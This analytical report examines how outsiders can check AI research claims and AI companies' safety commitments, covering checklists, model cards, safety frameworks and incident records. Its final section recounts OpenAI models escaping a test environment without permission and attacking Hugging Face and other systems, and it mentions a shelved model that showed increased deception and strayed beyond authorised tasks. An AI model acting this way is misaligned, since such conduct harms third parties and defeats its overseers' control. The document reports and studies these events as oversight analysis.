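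Researchers had also begun to share more code and data before anyone required a checklist. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences and finds that the proportion sharing both code and data rose from 11 percent in 2014 to 64 percent in 2024. The paper estimates, from documentation rather than by repeating the experiments, that reproducibility rose from 28 to 64 percent over the same period. The estimate relies on an earlier study whose researchers reproduced 86 percent of the papers that shared code and data and 33 percent of those that shared only data.

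NeurIPS has since required authors to add a short justification to each checklist answer. According to the instructions reprinted in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), the organisers reject any paper without a checklist, ask reviewers to consider the answers, and publish the answers with the paper. Authors may still answer "no". According to the copy in *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a lack of code is not in itself a ground for rejection unless the code is central to the contribution. This rule gives authors less reason to lie, but the checklist therefore doesn't compel them to share their code.

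### Comparing the answers with the paper and the code

Few reviewers have time to verify 15 checklist answers, so NeurIPS tried using AI to do it in 2024. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. For each question, the assistant received the whole paper and the author's answer and justification, then returned a score and suggestions. Authors volunteered 234 papers before the deadline, and only they saw the results.

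In a survey afterwards, over 70 percent of the authors who responded found the assistant useful, and a similar share said they would revise their paper or their answers. Only 78 people responded, and those who liked the tool may have been more willing to respond. Of the 52 who described problems, 20 said the assistant was inaccurate and 14 said it was too strict. When authors submitted a paper twice, their justifications tended to be much longer the second time.

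Longer justifications are not necessarily more accurate. Goldberg and colleagues also had an AI model rewrite the justifications to be more persuasive, and the assistant became significantly more lenient although the papers hadn't changed. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4 and might be harder to mislead, but any assistant that reads only the paper and the checklist is comparing two statements by the same author. It can notice when error bars are missing, but it can't detect that an author invented them.

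The closest thing to a comparison of checklist answers with released code comes from a smaller conference, STAI-X 2026. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) used its own checklist, which authors completed for 36 accepted papers. For every table and figure with experimental results, they stated which command would reproduce it, how long that would take and whether the result was fully, partly or not reproducible. An AI agent then spent up to 30 minutes on each of the 133 results, inspecting the code and running what it could. A second agent reviewed the findings, and people decided which to raise with the authors.

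The agents obtained fresh output for only 48 results. Most of the 85 failures did not count against the authors, because the work would have taken too long or the authors had disclosed the limitation. The reviewers raised 20 issues across ten papers. Fourteen concerned missing code, and nine of those were in a single paper. Its authors acknowledged that several scripts listed as available were missing, then supplied them and corrected the checklist. All ten teams updated their code, and the reviewers eventually closed every issue, though in six cases the agent had only confirmed that the missing code now existed.

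These authors knew that someone would run their code and that an unresolved problem would keep their paper out of the proceedings. They were probably more careful than authors whose answers nobody checks, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate answers to the NeurIPS checklist are. The agents also surely missed some faults because their time was limited.

Dong and colleagues then tested how the authors' statements affected the audit. They repeated it on the ten papers with issues, three times with the completed checklists and three times with blank ones. The agents judged that the authors needed to act in 58 percent of assessments with the completed checklists and 72 percent with blank ones. Some of that difference is desirable, because authors had explained limits that would otherwise have looked like faults.

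In one case, though, the authors' instructions led the agents away from a problem. The checklist told them to assemble a table from saved results, and all three did so without rerunning the experiments. One of the agents without a checklist checked the code that had generated the data and found that its threshold differed from the paper's. The authors' instructions may all have been true, but an auditor who lets the audited organisation decide where to look can miss faults even if the organisation is honest.

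The agents made mistakes too. In the three audits of the same papers with completed checklists, they judged that 22, 25 and 21 results needed action. In a later check, one agent reported that a calculation was missing, but a human reviewer found it elsewhere in the code.

### Intention and execution

Keita and Homan argue that the NeurIPS checklist "verifies intention, not execution". An author who invented her results can answer yes to every question, and reviewers can't tell real numbers from made-up ones by looking at a table. Keita and Homan think other safeguards have the same weakness. Volunteers who test submitted code, for example, learn that it can produce results, but not that it produced the results in the paper.

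They want conferences to require a signed record of each experiment, which would work as follows:

1. An independent program watches the experiment run, without changing it or reading the data.
2. The program records the reported scores, the activity of the hardware, and digests of the code, settings and output. A digest is a short fingerprint computed with a hash function.
3. A service with no interest in the paper's acceptance signs the record with a key that the authors never hold.
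4. Anyone can check the signature with a public key and compare the paper with the record.

If an author changes one digit of the record, the signature no longer matches. An altered record can pass only if someone forges a signature or finds two records with the same digest, and the probability of either is practically zero. Keita and Homan have built such a system, K-Veritas, so they have a stake in the idea.

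The guarantee covers changes to the record, not the quality of the experiment, so a badly designed test would still receive a valid signature. Keita and Homan acknowledge that authors could still do extra runs that the program doesn't monitor and report only the best, or tamper with the operating system so that it gives the program false readings.

Their criticism of the checklist is right about fraud, but fraud is probably not the main problem. They cite a review of surveys in which about 2 percent of scientists admitted fabricating, falsifying or modifying data at least once. The true figure is likely higher, since few people confess to this and 14 percent said they had seen a colleague falsify data. But all 400 papers that Gundersen and Kjensmo examined were incompletely documented. A checklist can reduce such omissions by reminding honest researchers what they forgot to include, whereas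 a signed record mainly deters lying.

Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, make a milder proposal. They accept that many authors will never release their code, and would instead have them submit their experiment logs and the files containing their models' outputs, from which a reviewer could recalculate the scores. In a small trial with five experienced reviewers, this took about five minutes for a short evaluation script and 45 minutes to an hour for a long one. They concede that the files could be forged. They aren't replying to Keita and Homan, but they evidently care more about catching mistakes with little effort than about stopping a determined cheat.

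The most direct remedy is to repeat the experiments, which AI agents have made much cheaper. In July and August 2026 the AI company Hugging Face ran a public challenge, described on its page *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), in which people used coding agents to test claims from papers at ICML, another leading conference. A summary of the results by Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, gives these figures for 2,226 papers:

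| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | 51% |
| Every examined claim reproduced | 12% (266 papers) |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | 23% |
| Conflicting results from different teams | 11% (242 papers) |

A failed reproduction is weak evidence that a paper is wrong, because an automated judge decided the outcomes, participants chose their own papers, and many tests were small or lacked materials. Dong and colleagues report that the organisers withdrew one accusation after discovering that the reproduction had compared running times in different units. Still, 1,221 participants examined more than 2,000 papers in 19 days, whereas Raff needed six years for 255. Conferences could therefore check execution on this scale, although they would need people to review the verdicts.

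### Model cards

Many models have no paper, and most people who use a model never read one about it, so the model card may be the only account of how the developers tested it. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined all 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111, or 43 percent, had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

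| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers were much more likely to describe how they built a model than how they tested it or where it might fail. Over the period studied, training sections became more common, while limitations and evaluation sections became rarer. The keyword search used to identify these sections can miss those with unusual wording, and it does not measure their quality.

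Readers may learn little about a developer from a completed section of a model card. Of the 639 cards with an environmental section, 542 contained text that a model-building tool had inserted automatically. Developers may have written the section themselves on the other 97, about one in 330 of all the cards studied. The automatic figures are useful to anyone who wants to know a model's carbon emissions, but they aren't evidence that the developer cared about those emissions.

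Hugging Face hosts many student exercises and hobby projects, whose uploaders never promised an evaluation. These explain some of the low rates, since the most popular models had better cards (right-hand column). But more than half of even those cards had no evaluation section, and 61 percent had no limitations section.

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, graded model cards by hand against the original 2019 proposal, which asked for nine sections, including results for separate groups of people and a discussion of ethical risks. Their sample included cards from GitHub, from companies and from Hugging Face models with more than 5,000 downloads a month, a threshold that excluded most hobby projects. They found that most development teams had adopted the name "model card" without providing meaningful and comprehensive documentation.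 Information was especially scarce about how developers had collected their data, what the evaluation statistics meant and what they had done about ethics. Both open-source and commercial models had these gaps.

Bhat and colleagues then built a tool, DocML, to nudge developers towards better model cards. It works inside the notebooks in which data scientists write and run their code, so they can draft and inspect the card while developing the model instead of afterwards. It prompts them to fill in the sections listed in the proposal, particularly those on ethics. In a laboratory study with 16 participants, those given DocML adopted better ways of managing their documentation and thought more deliberately about ethical concerns.

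The result resembles that of the password experiments at the University of Bonn, in which one sentence asking for security changed what many programmers did. People will often do a neglected task if something reminds them at the right moment. But a laboratory study of 16 people can't show whether the effect lasts, and developers who see a prompt every day may start responding to it without much thought. Better model cards wouldn't necessarily mean better-tested models, though a developer who has to fill in an empty evaluation section might notice that she has nothing to put there.

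### Reasons for leaving things out

Page limits are a plausible reason for missing details in papers. The papers Raff found hardest to follow were about three to six pages shorter than the others. But adding an appendix made no significant difference to readability, so authors who had extra space may not have used it for the details he needed. Page limits can't explain why model cards lack detail, because web pages have no length limit.

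Authors also say they lack time. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) lists too little time to tidy up code among the barriers to sharing it. Hicsonmez and colleagues reject this excuse because if the software is a mess, the results may be too. For their study, Liang and colleagues had a Hugging Face employee write detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and each card took about 40 minutes. This rough estimate applies mainly to developers who had already tested their models but didn't report it, since running an evaluation takes far longer than writing about one.

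Commercial secrecy is a better explanation for companies, but not a complete one. At NeurIPS in 2019, authors from industry seldom provided code with their first submission, yet most said they had done so by the final version. Secrecy can justify withholding code or training data, but it is a weaker reason for not listing a model's known limitations, unless the company is worried about customers reading them.

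Documentation does little to improve a paper's chance of acceptance. In Magnusson and colleagues' data, reviewers rated papers with code as more reproducible but accepted them at almost the same rate as papers without it. They still accepted 28.9 percent of papers that presented a new dataset without sharing it or describing how it was collected, compared with 39.4 percent of all papers.

Later rewards are larger but less certain. Liang and colleagues found a moderate increase in downloads after they added the 42 cards. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that papers with public code received more than twice as many citations on average, though good papers may be more likely to come with code. The prospect of citations has not kept sharing on the rise, since the share of accepted papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five conferences that Hicsonmez and colleagues examined.

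*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rates disclosure by developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many products depend. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. This doesn't prove that any particular company became more secretive, because harder questions or a change in the companies covered can also lower the average. The index also measures disclosure in general, not whether a company published a promised safety report on time.

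In the index, companies tended to disclose that they had evaluated their models' capabilities and risks, but they were less open about their methods, the involvement of outsiders and whether test questions had appeared in the training data. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. Without those details, outsiders can't judge how reliable the results are.

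The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored near the middle. The researchers suggest that major companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from a high one.

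## AI companies' published commitments checked against the record

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Apple, signed the same eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to have testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, to report publicly what the models could do, and to protect the models' weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy. Because all 16 made the same promises, outsiders can only tell the more careful companies from the less careful ones by looking at what they did next.

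### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from insiders. They searched for public evidence that each company met each indicator. For indicators about a particular model, they used the company's main model at the end of 2024.

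On average, companies met 52 percent of the 30 indicators. OpenAI came first with 25 (83 percent), Anthropic second with 80 percent and Apple last with 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

Those 11 companies may protect their weights very well. A company that protects its weights without saying so gets the same zero as one that leaves them unprotected, and describing the defences in detail could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but at least one company met each of the security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without much risk.

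High scores are also hard to interpret. OpenAI and Microsoft earned credit for protecting model weights by stating that they had a secure research environment with controlled access, but the researchers could not inspect the environment or its access controls. The study therefore mostly compares what companies promised with what they later said. The average score for marking audio and images as AI-generated was 92 percent, but half of the companies don't make models that generate either and mostly passed automatically. Meta received credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

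The wording of the commitments also made them hard to score. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76 percent of them, compared with about 50 percent if they had tossed coins. The whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague commitments, such as one to "empowering trust and safety teams". A company's own staff may also disagree about whether it has kept such commitments.

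Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, while those in September averaged less than 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect the early signers' practices fitted the commitments better. But the early group also included most of the largest AI developers, which have more staff to document their practices.

### What the safety frameworks promise

Since an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, 12 companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for testing their most capable models and acting on the results. Ideally, a framework has rules that specify what protection each danger requires. Under such a rule, if tests show that a model could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, the company must show that its safeguards would prevent this. If it can't, it must stop developing or releasing the model until it can.

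*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The researchers, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. However, a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so most companies could promise much more than they do.

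These scores measure what the companies promise, not what they do, which may be more or less than their frameworks require. The main obstacle to checking is that many of the promises are too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has broken them. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and all 12 scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept.

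A company that says it "may consider" a pause if a risk becomes "severe" can keep this promise by pausing, by briefly discussing a pause, or by deciding that the risk isn't severe. Careful and careless companies would both comply, so an outsider can't use compliance to distinguish them. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking a commitment.

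The frameworks are also weak on who checks decisions. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to a risk executive's. An engineer at one of the other companies could sincerely believe in its framework and still not know who has the authority to stop a release.

### The dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers

A California law, in force since January 2026, lets the largest AI developers write their own safety frameworks but requires them to follow what they write. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accuses OpenAI of breaking this law at least three times, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*.

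The dispute concerns the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with the law. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. It describes tiers from 1 to 3 for three of the four. The Midas Project found that OpenAI had published no tier in any category for a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, for GPT-5.6 itself in July or for GPT-6 Astra in September.

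Whether this broke a commitment depends on the wording:

| Subject | What OpenAI wrote |
|---|---|
| Estimating risk | It uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" |
| Deciding whether to accept a risk | It reviews the tiers for each category |
| Reporting at launch | It publishes "details of these assessments" |
| Harmful manipulation | Its approach is "exploratory", and it lists no tiers |
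| Loss of control | It lists three tiers, but most of this scheme is also "exploratory" |

OpenAI promised to publish details of its assessments but never explicitly promised to publish the tiers. The complaint about harmful manipulation is especially weak because there are no tiers for OpenAI to report.

OpenAI told Forlini it was "confident" it had complied with the law. It said its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. It had published assessments of the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models under the older framework, and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyberattacks.

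This is a good answer for cyberattacks, because a reader who knows that OpenAI gave Astra its highest danger rating loses little by not also seeing a tier. It is a poor answer for loss of control, which the older framework doesn't assess, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI may have assessed that risk privately, or may consider the tests it reported under other headings sufficient. But if the published reports contain no details of a loss-of-control assessment, OpenAI seems to have broken its promise about reporting, regardless of how it handled the tiers. A court would have to decide whether it also broke the law, and Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear.

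The Midas Project has made similar accusations before. In February 2026 it said that OpenAI had failed to keep its safety commitments when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company rated "high" for cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI violated California’s AI safety law* (2026). In July it argued that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, may also have broken the law by not publishing required information, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. Because a watchdog looks for breaches, its accusations can't show how often companies keep their commitments. Measuring that would require listing every checkable commitment a company has made and following up on each one.

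The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, over a testing incident in July 2026, alleges more broadly that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. The state still has to prove this, but the lawsuit may force OpenAI to hand over internal records that no rating organisation can obtain.

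### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic openly changed its promise, which differs from what the Midas Project alleges about OpenAI. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out capability levels and the protections each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0, which dropped this commitment.

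Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, because the least careful developers would set the pace. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes this argument and reports that the AI industry had not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for. One executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member preferred a flexible response to one that tied the company "to the mast".

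Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything, as the blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Critics ask why any other company would keep such a promise if Anthropic, which has emphasized safety more than its rivals, can't.

On a literal reading, Anthropic revised the policy and did not breach it. The first version committed the company to updating the policy regularly. The critics mainly object that Anthropic removed the rule, not that it trained a model when the rule required a pause. The company announced the change, gave reasons and kept the old versions on its website.

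A promise to pause is meant to bind a company when pausing becomes expensive. If the company can withdraw the promise at that moment, it gives little assurance. Suppose ten companies promise to pause at a certain danger level (the figures are invented), and three of them approach it without adequate protections. Two rewrite their policies before reaching it, and the third pauses. An auditor who counted broken promises would find none, even though only one of the three companies paused as originally promised.

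Anthropic's argument about competition may well be right, but the company could have made it in 2023, when it already had competitors. Its expectation that other companies and governments would follow seems to be what changed. An outsider reading the original policy could not have known how much the promise depended on that expectation. Psychologists have similarly found that people's intentions predict their behaviour poorly if those intentions change before the time comes to act.

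Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also added provisions for published risk reports and outside reviews of them, and it has an appendix on how Anthropic's commitments depend on competitors. The new commitments are weaker than the promise they replaced but easier to verify, because outsiders can more readily check whether a report has appeared than whether a company was close to a level at which it should have paused.

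The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a rating of AI companies by a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since said they could support a pause, but only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. No company offered to go first, and nobody has defined what would trigger or end such a pause.

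OpenAI also began revising its Preparedness Framework after Astra came close to the critical level for cyberattacks, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A company may respond to such an experience by tightening rules that were too loose, or by relaxing them because they are inconvenient. To tell which, outsiders need to compare both versions and check whether the new one allows anything the old one forbade.

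### Commitments that held at a cost

A careless company can publish a safety framework as easily as a careful one, but it is probably less willing to delay a product for safety reasons. Commitments that a company keeps even when doing so hurts its business are therefore better evidence of how it will behave.

On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

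The shelving matched an earlier policy statement in which OpenAI promised to slow or stop systems it couldn't sufficiently safeguard. OpenAI also said it had introduced a compulsory alignment evaluation for Astra before wider internal use. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, says the company's stricter requirements are slowing releases.

The decision shows that OpenAI's safety tests can stop a release. It is less clear how much OpenAI gave up by making it. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers may have waited only a month or so longer than planned. Businesses also don't want to buy a model that deceives them and strays from its task, so a company that cared only about sales might have held this one back too. A better test of OpenAI's commitment to safety would be whether it held back a model that worked well for customers but was dangerous to other people.

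The only case outsiders can see is also the one where OpenAI stopped a release. OpenAI designed the tests, set the standard and announced the failure. Nobody outside the company knows whether other models passed narrowly or whether OpenAI ever lowered the standard.

OpenAI also says that it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models to improve their safety and security, which somewhat weakened its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of a company post. In the post, OpenAI proposes shared rules for the industry because a company that restrains itself alone can fall behind, which is close to Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds about 20 percent in computing overhead. Given how much OpenAI spends on computing, that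 is a substantial recurring expense and hard to explain as publicity alone. However, OpenAI adopted the monitoring after a serious incident, when it had strong reasons to act.

Anthropic also lost a Pentagon contract by keeping a commitment, according to the Future of Life Institute. It refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The institute's reviewers nevertheless criticised the company's other military work, including a reported link to an air strike on a school in Iran. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human made the final decision.

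The same company gave up a contract to keep one commitment but rewrote another. It may have done so because keeping the first meant losing a customer, while a long pause could have made it lose its place among the leading developers. If so, a company's record on promises that require moderate sacrifices may not predict what it will do about those that require the largest.

### What outside ratings can observe

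The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, is the most recent broad rating of company safety practice. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. This table gives the overall grade and the grades for four of the six areas.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
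| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | D- |

The three leading companies did best at sharing information and worst at "existential safety," which means preparing to control AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

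The experts worked mainly from public documents and a survey that only five of the nine companies answered. The institute says it can't verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also can't easily distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. xAI, which had answered earlier surveys, did not answer this one, and its overall grade fell from D to F. Some of that drop may reflect the missing response, especially since answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators.

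One of the index's six areas includes evidence of observed behaviour, namely models' scores on safety benchmarks run by other organisations and the record of publicly reported incidents. These measure the finished product, though, and a good score doesn't show that the company would delay a release. The institute concedes that it may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to document. The ratings therefore offer little evidence about whether staff see themselves as careful, or whether that self-image makes any difference.

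Where the index discusses staff, it mostly discusses their power. The reviewers want OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to override its Safety Advisory Group, and they can't tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Meta's written whistleblowing policy looked reasonable, but the reviewers thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Even an outsider who knew that the safety staff at all three companies were sincere would still need to know what happens when they object.

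The panel may also have graded more strictly than other experts would. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, since their customers can add their own safety controls. Strict grading could lower every company's grade without changing the ranking, but a preference for one way of releasing models could change the ranking too.

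Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also took the top three places in Wang and colleagues' study, followed by Microsoft, which the index doesn't cover. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both groups relied heavily on what the companies had published. The index also uses SaferAI's criteria for grading frameworks. A company with a large and candid communications staff would probably do well in all three assessments, regardless of what its engineers did.

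Outside auditors with access to internal records could check some of the unverified claims on which the ratings rely. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire such auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

Nobody has yet tested whether the grades predict anything. OpenAI ranked first in risk assessment in the July index, which used evidence collected up to 3 June. Also in July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. One incident can't show that the grade was wrong, because a company that tests more powerful models has more opportunities for such a failure, and other companies may have had incidents that they didn't notice or report.

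## What safety incidents inside AI companies revealed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models left the test environment without permission and, without being told to, attacked Hugging Face, a few other organisations and some of OpenAI's own systems. The incident is also evidence about the company, because outsiders later learned what some OpenAI employees had noticed beforehand and what they had told their managers.

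### The Hugging Face incident

In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that it had run the tests without the safeguards it uses for the public so that it could measure the models' full abilities, and that its own security team had discovered the activity. Five weeks later it published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The sequence below draws on that summary and on two news articles about the technical report, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

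| Date | What people at the two companies did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet when it wasn't allowed to |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team opened an incident after an outage, made repairs and let testing resume |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face peaked without OpenAI noticing |
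| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19–21 July | Another alert led OpenAI to its own models, and it said so publicly |

OpenAI's security team discovered the activity three days after Hugging Face had announced it and about seven weeks after other OpenAI staff had seen the first signs. The company may not have known about those signs when it wrote its first announcement. By then the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, although OpenAI says its customers' data were not affected.

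According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July were unaware of some of what the team had seen in May and of what it meant. This is a clear example of what Argyris and Schön described, an organisation that knows less than its members do. The team's observations didn't reach the people who decided whether testing should resume.

OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but it did not monitor these tests. Knight, CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and the makers of the Therac-25 had similar gaps in their safeguards.

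OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company improved the monitoring using lessons from the incident and then tested it on the same incident.

The on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June are harder to judge. OpenAI's technical report says early signals "could have triggered" a faster response, and its summary says they "should have". Both judgements were made in hindsight, and nobody has published how many similar alerts the staff dealt with that month. If there were hundreds, letting the test run may have been reasonable under the rules they had.

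Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. They could therefore study what the models did at the height of the attack, but not the missed signs in May and June. Those signs reveal more about the company's habits, and the public account of them comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

### The employees' emails

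Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives, worried that the company wasn't monitoring tests of its newest models closely enough to judge how advanced they were or to keep them secure. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) revealed the exchange in September. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response to the emails, according to Business Standard, which reprinted part of the article.

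A Chinese summary of the article, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), includes OpenAI's reply. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company took every security concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said it was improving its practices but recognised that it had to move faster. In the remarks reported there, he neither confirmed nor denied what the two employees had said.

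The Times saw the emails, so there is good evidence that the employees gave a warning. The claim that nothing changed depends on the employees' word. It is also unclear whether the emails were about the tests that later went wrong, and what exactly the employees wanted the company to do. But they described the kind of weakness that OpenAI later admitted.

If their account is right, this is the case in which an engineer asks for time to test and the manager ships the product anyway. A researcher who surveyed the two employees would have correctly concluded that they cared about safety but learned nothing about whether OpenAI monitored its tests. The executives may have cared too, and may have thought that the existing protections were good enough or that a delay was not worthwhile.

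One exchange can't show how OpenAI usually treats such warnings. An employee whose manager takes her advice has little reason to call a journalist, so leaks come mostly from dissatisfied employees. Two companies might each receive 40 warnings a year, with one acting on 35 and the other on five (the figures are invented). If each then had a serious accident after ignoring a warning, newspapers would print much the same story about both. No one has counted the warnings that OpenAI or any other AI company heeded.

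Fear of retaliation keeps some complaints from becoming public. In 2024 a group of current and former employees published an open letter asking AI companies for more transparency and better protection for whistleblowers. Several OpenAI employees endorsed it anonymously because they feared retaliation, one of the organisers said in a newspaper article carried by the NZ Herald. The group also accused OpenAI of using restrictive non-disparagement agreements, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Leaks may therefore understate the number of warnings, even if they exaggerate the share that managers ignore.

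Outside security researchers had similar experiences with OpenAI, which makes the employees' account more believable. In July a firm called Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. OpenAI's head of information security first complained about the lengths the researchers had gone to, then apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. In September a nonprofit, the Objective-See Foundation, reported a flaw that could expose a user's private chats. The report made no progress until one of the researchers contacted people he knew at OpenAI, who responded promptly, and the company fixed the flaw. Security researchers want recognition and larger rewards, so they aren't neutral either, but their motives differ from those of unhappy employees.

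### Older warnings at OpenAI

Some OpenAI employees had been complaining about security since before the company released ChatGPT in late 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). They told executives and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain the company's secrets fairly easily. Anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some employees came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

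OpenAI answers that it keeps its most sensitive work separate, under strict access controls, and invests heavily in security. These employees were worried about theft, whereas the two who wrote the emails were worried about tests, so it would be wrong to treat their complaints together as evidence that OpenAI ignored warnings about runaway models for four years. In both cases, people attributed the company's response to competition.

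In 2022, Microsoft reportedly tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the approval of a safety board it shared with OpenAI. The allegation came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who helped organise the 2024 letter. The companies had a formal check, so if his account is accurate, the problem was that someone could start a test without it, which more conscientious board members could not have prevented.

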